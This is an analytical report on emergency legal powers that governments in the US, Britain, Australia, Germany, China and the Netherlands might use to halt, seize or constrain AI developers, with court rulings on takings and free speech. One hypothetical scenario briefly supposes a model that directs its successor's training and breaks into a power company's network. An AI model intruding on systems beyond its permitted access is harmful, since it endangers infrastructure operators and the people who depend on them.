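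A trusteeship gives the state effective control by letting it cast the votes while the owner keeps the shares. At an AI developer, it would transfer every board decision to the state at once, so the government would not need to draft a list of vetoes. The German government nationalised Gazprom Germania within eight months, but it kept renewing the Rosneft trusteeship for more than three years while Rosneft remained the owner.

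Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, lets ministers make regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The need must be urgent, and existing law must be too slow or too weak. The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament can, including taking property, though they cannot create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison. They lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case.

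Ministers did not use the Civil Contingencies Act even in the Covid pandemic. In 2025 Reynolds said he preferred to ask for Parliament's consent instead of "seeking to meet the threshold", according to Hansard. That was in one sense the more democratic choice, but the Act would have made him come back to Parliament within a month, whereas the law he got had no end date and stayed in use for 15 months.

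### AI bills waiting in the drawer

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", which the Cairo Review interprets as an early sign of contingency planning. The same words appear in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Their bill would require the Energy Department to test advanced models. It would also bar developers from deploying a model without taking part in the testing, and fine violators at least $1 million a day.

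The bill would require the department to prepare options for Congress in case superintelligence seemed likely, and nationalisation would be one of them. Congress would still have to pass another law before the government could take over a company. The bill also defines deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so a company could use a new model for its own research without breaking the bill's ban on deployment.

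The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law. If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. California's proposed shutdown order is closer to a real emergency power, but legislators have not yet enacted it.

Britain has even less that is specific to AI. Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which fell when the parliamentary session ended in spring 2026, would have created a new regulator with no power to intervene. The more relevant Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was introduced in November 2025. As introduced, it would bring large data centres under cyber security regulation and let ministers direct regulated companies when a threat to their systems endangers national security. Whether it has passed is unconfirmed. In any case, stopping a model's owner from using it would be a strained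 use of a power to give directions about data centre security.

The steel Act may be the best available British draft. A government lawyer could change the industry, the purpose and the trigger in an afternoon, but agreeing on what the new law should cover would take longer. A government that expects to need such a law would therefore do well to publish a draft beforehand, so that critics could find mistakes while there was still time to fix them.

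### From Monday to Friday

Suppose a developer announces on Monday that its newest model will run the training of its successor, starting the following week. People will monitor the process, but the model will choose the data, adjust the methods and launch the computing jobs. No one has been hurt and no system has been broken into. In each country below, the government wants to intervene and has jurisdiction over the company, its staff and its chips.

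**United States.** Officials could ask the company to wait, and after the events of June many executives would agree. They could also send an export letter ordering the company to keep the model away from foreign nationals. According to Anthropic, the Fable 5 order came with a 90-minute deadline, so such a letter could easily arrive before Friday. It would remove foreign researchers from the project and might delay the run, but American staff could continue. If the Defense Production Act's temporary powers are still in force, officials could demand the training plan. The president's sanctions powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, so they are a poor fit for an American company's own research. No federal law clearly lets officials forbid the run, and a single senator could keep Congress from passing such a law by Friday.

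British ministers would struggle to use the Civil Contingencies Act on the announcement alone, because they would need evidence that serious damage was about to occur, and a plan to train a model is weak evidence of that. They could pass a new law instead. If they had a draft ready, they could introduce it on Wednesday, have it in force by Thursday and send officials in on Friday morning. Without a draft, they would probably take longer. The steel bill took 12 days from the discovery that raw materials were being diverted, even though officials had already been negotiating with the company for two years.

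Australia's minister can use the step-in powers only if an incident harms critical infrastructure or is about to. The minister probably could not use them against a company that lets its own model use its own computers, because that is not a cyberattack. If the model broke into a power company's network, the minister could use them within hours. The government does not have a majority in the Senate, so it would need other senators' votes to pass a new law.

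**Germany.** The energy law behind the Rosneft trusteeship does not cover AI, and foreign trade law would help only if a foreign buyer or a cross-border transaction was involved. But the German parliament can pass new law quickly. In October 2008 the cabinet approved a €480 billion bank rescue on a Monday, and both chambers passed it by that Friday. The government and the opposition broadly agreed that the rescue was needed, but they might not agree on the need for emergency control of an AI training run.

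Chinese officials would not have to wait for a statute, because Beijing already steers companies through informal guidance, as The Cairo Review describes. A telephone call might be enough to make a company change its plan, and outsiders would probably not learn whether it had been ordered to or had chosen to.

If the successor takes 29 days to train and the run starts the following Monday, a law passed in the second week would still take effect with more than half the training left. A bill that took 62 days would pass a month after the run had finished. Ordering a pause would also be fairly simple, because officials can do that without understanding how the model chooses its training data. They would need that understanding to decide when the run could resume, and the company would be asking them for an answer every day because it would have 100,000 chips idle at $2 an hour each.

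## When the company, its models or its owners are in another country

Each government in the Monday-to-Friday example had jurisdiction over the company, its staff and its chips. Real developers are more spread out across countries. Google DeepMind has its head office in London and its owner in California, and many developers rent chips in countries where they employ hardly anyone. A state can enforce an order only against people and property within its reach, so a company may obey the order in one country while the work continues in another.

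Control can cross a border in four main ways:

| What happens | Who can act | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign buyer gains control of a domestic developer | The developer's home state, through investment screening | Days to freeze a pending deal, weeks or months to review it |
| A parent company moves weights or staff out of a subsidiary's country | The state they are leaving, if its order is already in force; afterwards, mainly the state they have reached | Minutes to copy weights, weeks to move staff |
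| A developer moves its headquarters abroad | The old home state, through consent rules, export law or limits on the founders' travel | Months, because people and contracts have to move too |
| A host state takes hold of a data centre or office | The host state, with police or an administrator; the home state can tell the company to lock its systems remotely | Hours on either side |

### A Dutch order and a Chinese factory

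Nexperia, a former Philips business based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, or about $4.5 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia's plants in Germany and Britain make most of its silicon wafers. Workers in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut the wafers into chips, package them and test them. Before the dispute, about 70 per cent of shipments came from one site in Dongguan, in southern China (Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026)).

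The Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, later sent parliament a timeline in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Karremans, 2025). According to the letter, his ministry heard on 18 September 2025 that Nexperia was improperly moving money, technology and intellectual property to a foreign company controlled by Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. There were also advanced plans to close or shrink the European factories and laboratories once enough had moved. Zhang, who founded Wingtech, disputes the charge of mismanagement. His lawyers told a Dutch court that he was trying to guide Nexperia through geopolitical trouble (The Independent, *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*).

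Karremans signed an order under the Goods Availability Act on 30 September, 12 days after the first reports. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that no minister had used the Act since it came into force in 1952. The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year. The minister could block or reverse decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a European company, but normal production could continue, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

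In a second letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025), Karremans said reports that the state had taken control were incorrect and described himself as a supervisor. He did not run the company, but he could veto the decisions he cared about, which is a narrow form of effective control.

The Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which specialises in company disputes, went further. On 1 October several Nexperia directors asked it to investigate the business, and it suspended Zhang the next day. After a hearing it appointed a temporary director with a casting vote and placed all but one of Wingtech's shares under an administrator's control. Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares but cannot use most of its votes. German ministers had obtained a similar result through their energy trusteeships, but the Dutch court acted on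 a request from inside the company.

China responded on 4 October by blocking Nexperia's Chinese sites and their subcontractors from exporting certain finished components (Trivium China, *The Netherlands announces suspension of state control over Nexperia*). Honda had to halt production of some cars. After Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of October, the White House announced in a fact sheet that the United States and China had been discussing how to restore Nexperia's deliveries. On 9 November, China eased its ban for chips with civilian uses.

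Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after signing it. He said that China now appeared to be granting export permits and that the court's measures gave him confidence. Nexperia still had to tell him when it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites.

The court's measures have lasted much longer than the minister's order. In February 2026 the judges ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. They found signs that, under the threat of sanctions, he had changed the company's strategy without consulting others inside it. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* stresses that the minister's order played no part in the ruling. The investigation could last until August 2029, according to IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026).

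By then the company had split in practice. The Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan and said the Chinese unit was ignoring its instructions. Nexperia also alleges that people on the Chinese side misappropriated company seals and opened unauthorised bank accounts. Chinese companies use seals to sign contracts, so whoever holds the seal can often bind the business, whatever the board in Nijmegen decides.

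John Chang, the Chinese unit's chief executive, says instead that headquarters cut his factory off from wafers, computer systems and data, so he built a separate supply chain to protect customers. *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026), published on a Chinese state website, reports his claim that the unit now makes almost everything locally and shipped more than 40 billion chips in 11 months. Those are the company's own figures. The Dutch side is meanwhile adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

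The Dutch authorities could control the headquarters, the votes and the European plants, but they could not make managers in Dongguan follow instructions or prevent China from stopping chip exports. Karremans achieved his first aim, since the European factories are still there, but his intervention divided the company and left carmakers he had meant to protect short of chips.

Nexperia's two halves needed each other's wafers and packaging, so both governments had a reason to bargain. By contrast, if an AI developer were divided, a foreign office that already had a copy of the weights and enough chips could run the model without headquarters from the first day. It would fall behind later, when it stopped receiving new research.

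### How China undid Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus, launched in March 2025, is an AI agent for tasks such as market research and coding. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After an American investor led a $75 million funding round, the company closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and re-incorporated its parent in Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) says the move let it bypass US limits on investment in Chinese AI companies. Meta bought Manus in December for more than $2 billion.

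Chinese regulators began reviewing the sale in January 2026. In March the authorities stopped two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, prohibited the investment and told the parties to cancel it, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The investigation concerned export controls and technology transfer laws, according to Small's *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (2026). Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law".

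China was trying to reverse the completed sale of Manus, a Singaporean company, to Meta, an American one. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its own staff to phase the product out, while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). A person briefed on Beijing's thinking had been too sceptical in telling the Financial Times that a finished deal is hard to unwind and that China's order was mostly a warning to others.

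On 11 August, 225 days after the purchase, Manus announced that it was becoming independent again. It would delete data that certain users had generated since Meta took over (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)). Manus told users that it had to do this "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026)).

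The company's legal address had not protected it. Chinese authorities could reach two of the founders in person, and Meta earns roughly a tenth of its revenue from advertisers based in China, so both sides of the sale had something to lose there. Neither side has publicly explained why it gave in, and other pressure may have mattered more.

Beijing could not fully reverse the deal by unwinding it. Meta had already built Manus's technology into some of its products, and Meta's engineers still know what they learned. Manus also ran largely on models from other developers, so there were no frontier weights to return. If there had been, Chinese officials would have had no way to verify a promise by Meta to delete its copies.

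### Limits on travel

Press reports suggest that the restriction on Manus's founders is part of a wider pattern. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets or be detained there. The Information reported soon afterwards that some employees of the AI developer DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. China has not published a general rule for AI staff, so outsiders don't know how many people are affected or whether companies impose some of the limits themselves.

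An exit ban is the fastest way to keep know-how in a country, because border officers can enforce it the same day. But it works only on people who are still inside, and it gives ambitious researchers a reason to leave early. According to Small, the Manus decision alarmed founders and investors who had hoped to avoid both governments by moving to Singapore. Some may now start their companies abroad, before they have any technology Beijing would want to protect.

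### Could Britain keep Google DeepMind's work at home?

Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in January 2014. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its Google Brain team, and the combined unit builds Google's Gemini models with staff on both sides of the Atlantic. In a hypothetical case, Google decides to move a new model's weights from a British data centre to the United States and transfer the 200 researchers who know it best, and British ministers want to stop both.

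The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets UK ministers call in deals for review and then block them, attach conditions or reverse them. It covers only deals completed since 12 November 2020, so ministers can't use it to undo Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind. But the Act would work well if Google sold DeepMind to a Gulf investment fund. AI is one of 17 sectors in which buyers of large stakes must notify the government and wait for approval, and a sale without approval is void.

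Ministers would find it much harder to use the Act to stop weights being moved within Google. The Act covers assets as well as companies, and its definition of an asset includes software, algorithms and other valuable information. But ministers can act only if someone gains a right or interest that lets them use the asset, or control its use, more than before. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, which would have gained such a right. Google may already have that right over the weights, in which case ministers could not use the Act to stop the move.

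Whether the Act applies depends on contracts that the public cannot see. DeepMind's British company has reported that its income comes from research for other companies in the group, which suggests that an American affiliate may own the results. If so, copying the weights to California would not change who may use them, and the Act probably would not apply. If the British company instead owns the weights and licenses them to its parent for the first time, ministers have a decent argument that the Act applies.

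They would also have to explain why a transfer to the United States, Britain's closest intelligence partner, would endanger national security. Losing a valuable industry is not enough under the Act.

Even if the Act applied, a company could send a model abroad before ministers stopped it. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry in about 27 minutes. The Act's initial review lasts up to 30 working days, but ministers can make an interim order freezing a transfer as soon as they have called it in. They would need to know of the plan beforehand, and no one has to notify them of a transfer of assets. A company that broke the order could be fined up to 5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or about $17.5 billion on the 2024 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent. Executives could go to prison for up to five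 years.

Export control is better suited to sending a file abroad, because British law treats an electronic transfer of controlled technology as an export even between two offices of the same company. But the British control list does not name AI model weights. The rules on unlisted items mainly concern weapons of mass destruction and military use in embargoed countries, and a general licence already allows most listed civilian technology to go to the United States. Ministers would have to add weights to the list and exclude them from that licence, which they can do by regulation, without an act of Parliament. When they added quantum and semiconductor technologies in 2024, the change took effect about three weeks after they announced it. A similar delay would give a company ample time to send a 2-terabyte file abroad before the control applied.

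Neither law would keep the researchers in Britain. Export control can cover documents, code and some technical assistance, but British law doesn't stop an engineer taking a job in California. Ministers can withdraw a British passport in the public interest, though they have mostly used this power against terrorism suspects, and many of DeepMind's researchers hold foreign passports. DeepMind has reportedly made some staff wait up to a year before joining a competitor, but that restriction wouldn't help the government if Google itself wanted them to move.

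A new law modelled on the Steel Industry Act would give ministers the most power, since it could let them order DeepMind's British company and its staff to keep the weights where they are. It would be strongest if Google trained and stored the model only in Britain.

Britain probably could not control a Google model by taking over the company's London office and British servers. Google trains its large models on its own chips, spread over several data centres, and doesn't publish where it keeps the weights. If a full copy is in the United States, British ministers can forbid London staff to work on the model and can take control of the British servers, but Google can keep running the American copy. It could also withdraw the London office's access within hours, as Nexperia's headquarters did to its Dongguan plant.

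Britain would then be in roughly China's position in that dispute, hosting an essential part of someone else's company. But while China had a factory that could find new suppliers, Britain would have only a few hundred researchers, without a model or enough chips and all free to leave. The practical course is therefore to make an agreement with Google while relations are good. Google might, for instance, agree to give notice before it moves a research group, or to keep a working copy of certain models in Britain under joint control. It would want something in return, such as electricity for data centres or public contracts.

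### When two states command the same company

The Nexperia case has now produced conflicting orders. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its directors in a Dongguan court, seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of control. It accuses them of cooperating with "discriminatory restrictive measures" by the Dutch government. The wording resembles that of China's 2021 law against foreign sanctions, which lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps carry out such measures. In August the court froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia (2026) replied that the freeze did not affect its daily operations.

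On 11 November the Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan within seven days, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech had demanded an end to the Dutch investigation in one claim and, in the other, all the shares in Nexperia, free of charge, if the investigation continued. The court also forbade Wingtech to use a Dongguan ruling of 2 November to stop Nexperia selling assets or looking for investors. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the order has no legal effect in China.

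Most of the obligations carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, capped at €100 million per obligation and €300 million overall. A company that ignored one obligation would reach its cap in 20 days. The overall cap is about 7 per cent of what Wingtech paid for Nexperia, so the fines alone may not persuade Wingtech to give up a claim to the whole company. The Dutch court has more leverage over Wingtech through the shares, which are in the Netherlands and under the court's administrator.

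The two sides also disagree about what the administrator and temporary director intend. Wingtech told the Shanghai stock exchange that they had proposed to leave it the Chinese companies and sell control of the rest to outside investors, which it called expropriation. The administrator and director reply that Wingtech misrepresented confidential talks and that they have not decided to reduce its stake, but they do intend to ask investors about a majority or a minority holding.

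An AI developer could face a similar conflict much faster. If Washington told Google to keep a new model from foreign nationals, as it told Anthropic with Fable 5, most of DeepMind's London staff would lose access that day. British equality law treats discrimination by nationality as a form of race discrimination, and an American order, unlike a British statute, is not a defence. British arms companies have long had this difficulty with US rules on military technology, and usually deal with it through licences and special agreements, which take months to arrange.

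If Britain then passed an emergency law requiring the London office to keep the model running for hospitals, Google would have to break either American or British law. It would probably obey the US government, because its main data centres, most of its executives and its largest market are in the United States. Its British employees might obey the British government, because a British court could imprison them.

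Governments sometimes try to help companies resist foreign commands. A 1996 European Union regulation forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. Many stopped trading with Iran anyway because they feared losing the American market more than breaking the regulation. In 2021 the EU's highest court accepted that a company may sometimes be excused if complying with the regulation would cost it too much. Such a law gives a company an argument to use with the American government, but it does not reduce the threat from the United States.

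### Data centres on foreign soil

American developers are placing more of their computing power abroad. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a site in Abu Dhabi meant to grow into a campus drawing 5 gigawatts, several times the output of a typical nuclear reactor. The host state controls the land, the electricity and the police, so it could take physical possession of such a site in hours.

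A state can take control of a foreign business without first taking ownership of it, as Russia has shown. In July 2023 President Putin put the Russian subsidiaries of Danone, the French food company, and the brewer Carlsberg under temporary state management by decree. The parent companies remained the owners but lost control immediately. New managers can keep a yoghurt factory running, but they might not be able to run a data centre, because its foreign operator can lock accounts remotely and withdraw the keys that decrypt the stored weights.

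A server that is already running the model is more exposed, because it holds the weights in memory in a form the chips can use. Newer chips can encrypt that memory too, which makes theft harder but does not rule it out for a capable state with unlimited physical access. The developer's staff would have to shut the servers down before the police reached them. They might hesitate, because doing so would cut off every customer who relies on the site.

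A host government that seized a site without getting any model weights would still have the chips. With 100,000 of them, it could train a large model of its own in about a month, but it would also need engineers, data, spare parts and software updates, all of which the United States could try to withhold. Seizure would probably also end the country's supply of new chips, which gives a government that hopes to build an AI industry good reason to avoid it. The threat of seizure is more credible in a war, or when the government expects to lose its supply anyway.

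Local companies can also sue a foreign provider in the host state's courts. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off service to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days, without India having seized anything. Microsoft has thousands of employees and a large business in India, which may have made it more willing to settle than to defend its compliance with EU sanctions in an Indian court.

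### What allies can ask of American developers

Most allied countries host neither a leading developer nor much of its computing power, so their government testers depend on the goodwill of the companies and the US government. On its face, the Fable 5 order would have required a licence before British staff at the UK AI Security Institute could use either of Anthropic's models. The institute's technical skill makes companies want to work with it, but cannot protect its access from an American export order.

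The rules that replaced that order are no clearer on this point. Conner observes that it is unclear whether the unpublished White House framework also lets a developer show a model to another government. An allied security service might therefore not see a model with strong hacking abilities until the public does. The allies could reasonably ask Washington for a written exemption for a short list of government testing bodies. The United States would risk little by agreeing, because the testers already handle American secrets under other agreements.

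Allies have some power because they control access to their markets. The European Commission can restrict a model in the EU, and other countries could make a safety test a condition of sale. A developer could easily leave a country that provides 3 per cent of its revenue. If the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada together provided 30 per cent and imposed the same condition, the developer would probably hand over the model for testing. Blocking the model would hurt the allies' own businesses and hospitals, so the threat suits a modest demand, such as two weeks of access, better than a demand to stop training.

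The Netherlands has more specialised leverage because its government licenses exports by ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Refusing those licences would slow new chip factories over several years, but it would not affect the chips that American developers already have. ASML depends on American parts, including the light source in those machines, so the US government could retaliate quickly.

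Allies could bargain more effectively over what American developers still need from them, particularly sites and electricity for new data centres. Before construction begins, a government can use the permit or power contract to require access for testing, a locally held copy of a model or notice of a planned shutdown. Once the company has installed its chips, it has more to lose by leaving. But it would still have to obey an American export order, even if it had a contract with a British or Norwegian ministry, so the allies would need the US government's agreement as well as the company's.

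## What courts can stop and what the state must pay for

A company that objects to a government order can ask a court to cancel it or ask the state to compensate it for its losses. American judges apply different rules to the two claims, and a company can fail on both. The leading case on cancelling an order dates from 1952, when President Truman took control of the steel industry but left ownership with its shareholders.

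### Truman and the steel mills

On 8 April 1952, while American troops were fighting in Korea, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The steelworkers' union had called a nationwide strike to begin a few hours later. FindLaw reprints the order with the judges' opinions. Sawyer made the companies' presidents his operating managers. They continued to run the mills and could still pay dividends, but he could give them directions and set wages.

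The companies obeyed under protest and sued. Their lawyers reached a judge's home within half an hour of Truman's broadcast, but another judge refused emergency relief the next day. Judge David Pine then took over the case. When he asked whether the government believed the Constitution limited Congress and the courts but not the executive, its lawyer said yes. Pine issued an injunction against the seizure on 30 April, and an appeals court suspended it the same day, five to four. The Supreme Court heard the case on 12 May and upheld Pine's injunction on 2 June, six to three.

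No statute authorised Truman's seizure of the mills. Two laws allowed him to take property, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. It called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947 Congress had also refused to let presidents seize plants to settle labour disputes. Justice Hugo Black concluded that Truman had in effect made a law, which only Congress can do. Truman returned the mills at once, and the workers struck for 53 days.

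The government had also argued that the courts did not need to intervene, since the companies could claim compensation afterwards. Black doubted this because earlier cases suggested that owners might recover nothing for property that officials had taken unlawfully.

### Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote a more flexible opinion, which later courts have relied on more than Black's. He sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done:

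- If Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest and the challenger has a heavy burden.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend more on events than on legal theory.
- If the act conflicts with the will of Congress, the president has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the subject.

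Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had already provided other ways to deal with such a crisis. An order to an AI developer could fall into any of the three:

| Order | With a statute | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Halt a training run | Strong if the statute clearly covers training, but no current federal law does | Zone of twilight, since Congress has not legislated on training |
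| Release a model to the armed forces | Strong under Title I of the Defense Production Act, if that title is in force | Weak, because Congress has laid down how the president may compel supply |
| Retrain a model | Doubtful under Title I, strong under a new law that named retraining | Weak for the same reason, with a free-speech objection as well |

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, searched for laws that might fill the gap. One possible basis for a halt order is section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets a president seize or shut down certain electronic devices in a national emergency. Those devices might include servers, but Bullock and colleagues thought the government was unlikely to use this power. They concluded that a full system for licensing the training and release of models would almost certainly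 need new legislation.

A president who halted a dangerous training run without a statute would still have a better case than Truman had. Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman, thought a president could act alone in a grave emergency if Congress had provided no procedure for it, and Congress has provided none for stopping a training run. The company would cite failed AI bills, but a bill that never reached a vote is weaker evidence of what Congress wants than the amendment it rejected in 1947.

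The argument over retraining is closer, because the government has a statute to cite. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, replies that if Congress had meant to make companies supply products they do not ordinarily make, it should have said so clearly. Baker's view fits the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any agency power of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein cites the Supreme Court's recent ruling against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs as an example.

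### When control becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. In the steel case, Justice William Douglas treated the seizure as a taking and concluded that only Congress can authorise a seizure or approve one afterwards, because only Congress can raise the money to pay for it.

In two wartime cases, the US Supreme Court required compensation when the government took over a business, but not when it only ordered businesses to stop operating. In 1943 the government took possession of the Pewee Coal Company's mine to avert a strike, though the managers stayed. The Court ruled that this was a taking and that the government had to cover the losses it had caused, which came to $2,241.26. The year before, officials had closed gold mines to free workers and machinery for more urgent production. The owners lost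 far more than Pewee, but in 1958 the Court awarded them nothing because the government had never occupied or used the mines.

A government that took over a developer's servers and ran a model for the army would therefore probably have to compensate the developer, but one that ordered the developer to stop a training run probably would not, even if the halt did more damage to the developer.

The US Supreme Court applies a strict rule to physical occupation of private property. In 1982 it held that a law making a landlord accept a small cable-television box on her building was a taking, which requires compensation. In 2021 it reached the same conclusion about a California rule that let union organisers visit farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. An official embedded at an AI developer would spend more time on the premises than that. But the Court made an exception for reasonable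 inspections required as a condition of a permit, so a state with a licensing system could station officials at a developer with much less legal risk than one without.

A regulation can also be a taking if it destroys all of a property's value. The main case, from 1992, concerned an owner who could no longer build on two beachfront plots. The Court added that owners of goods for sale, unlike landowners, should expect that new rules might make their goods worthless. A model barred from the market would probably count as goods. It would also keep some value, because the company could still use it internally.

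Courts decide most other claims with a balancing test from 1978, which weighs the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested and the character of the government's action. The Fable 5 order has made this test harder for developers to win, because a company that starts training a model now can hardly claim it didn't expect officials to interfere with the release.

The test also governs temporary bans. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, partly because the land would recover its value afterwards. A model held back for 32 months would be obsolete, so a developer could fairly argue that this reasoning does not apply to models.

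Trade secrets are also property, and the Court held in a 1984 case about pesticide data that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep a company's secrets and then discloses them. A developer would have its strongest claim of this kind if the government ordered it to publish a model's weights. Confidential testing by officials might not require any compensation.

### Putting a price on weights and lost weeks

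Courts usually set compensation at what a willing buyer would have paid. Developers rarely sell the weights of a frontier model outright, so there are few prices to compare. A judge could use the cost of training, but a failed model can cost as much as a successful one. Expected profit is closer to what a buyer would care about, though it depends on how soon competitors catch up.

Suppose a model would earn $10 million a day while it was the best available and $2 million a day after a rival matched it. An order delays its launch by 30 days. If the rival would have needed more than 30 days to catch up, the company has lost $300 million. If the rival would have caught up after ten days, the company has lost ten days at $10 million and 20 days at $2 million, or $140 million. To calculate the loss, the judge would have to decide when a competitor could have finished a secret project, and the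 competitor may have changed its plans because of the order.

If officials copy a model's weights, the developer keeps the original and can still sell access, but it loses exclusive possession. That loss might be very small if the copy stays secure, or almost all of the model's value if the copy leaks.

American courts are reluctant to make the government pay for lost profits and goodwill, but one exception would help an AI developer. The army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War and ran it for more than three years. In 1949 the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for any lasting loss of the laundry's customers, because the owner could not serve them elsewhere in the meantime. An AI company could make the same argument if the state took over its servers.

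### Weights, code and compelled speech

A developer can also argue that an order violates its First Amendment right to free speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals court agreed that source code, which people write and read, was speech. The ruling did not extend to machine-readable object code, and it never became binding precedent. Courts in two later cases protected the expressive side of code but allowed the government to regulate what the code does.

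*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies these cases to the parts of a model. Training algorithms are probably protected speech, since engineers write them in readable text and discuss them with one another. Weights are more like object code, because nobody uses trillions of numbers to express an idea to another person. Outputs are probably protected, both because they are the speech of the user, who uses the model as a tool, and because listeners have a right to receive information.

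Mark and Scher expect courts to treat model weights as functional, though they acknowledge the objection that a language model's whole function is to produce language, so a rule about its weights is also a rule about speech. They are probably right about an order to halt training, which stops a computation before anyone has communicated anything. A ban on release is harder to separate from speech, because it also prevents the public from using the model to write.

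Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system, even if the First Amendment applies, if it has procedural safeguards. Under a 1965 ruling on film censorship, these include a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. They think courts would apply a much stricter test to an order forbidding researchers to publish their findings. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

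An order to retrain a model may compel speech. If a developer's choices about what its model will refuse are editorial, like a newspaper's choice of articles, then forcing the developer to remove a refusal makes it express values it rejects. Rozenshtein calls the issue unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic curation of social media is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends.

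The government could reply that a refusal to select a target is a function of a weapon, not an opinion. It could also cite a 2006 case in which the Court let Congress withhold money from universities whose law schools shut out military recruiters, partly because nobody would mistake the recruiters' message for the school's. These arguments seem persuasive for a special model on a classified network, but much less so if officials demand changes to what a public chatbot tells people about politics.

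A company can have a free-speech claim even when its model is not speech, because officials may not punish it for criticising them. Both courts that ruled on Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk accepted that its public statements were protected. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that they disagreed about whether the Pentagon had acted because of those statements.

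### Deference and evidence the company cannot see

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets courts cancel an agency's decision if the agency exceeded its powers, ignored a required procedure or acted arbitrarily. Judges look at the reasons and evidence the agency had when it decided. This hurt the Pentagon when Anthropic challenged three government actions in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon's only written justification was dated after two of those actions, and the court called the record "slim".

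Congress has exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from this kind of review. A developer challenging an order like the one against Fable 5 would therefore have to argue that officials plainly exceeded their powers under the Act or violated the Constitution. Those claims are harder to win than a claim that officials gave poor reasons.

Judges also defer to the executive on national security, but since 2024 they have been expected to decide for themselves what a statute means. They defer much more on predictions, such as whether a foreign army will obtain a model, because they lack the expertise and access to intelligence to make their own. A developer's best argument is therefore usually that the law does not authorise the order, with the claim that the danger is exaggerated as a fallback.

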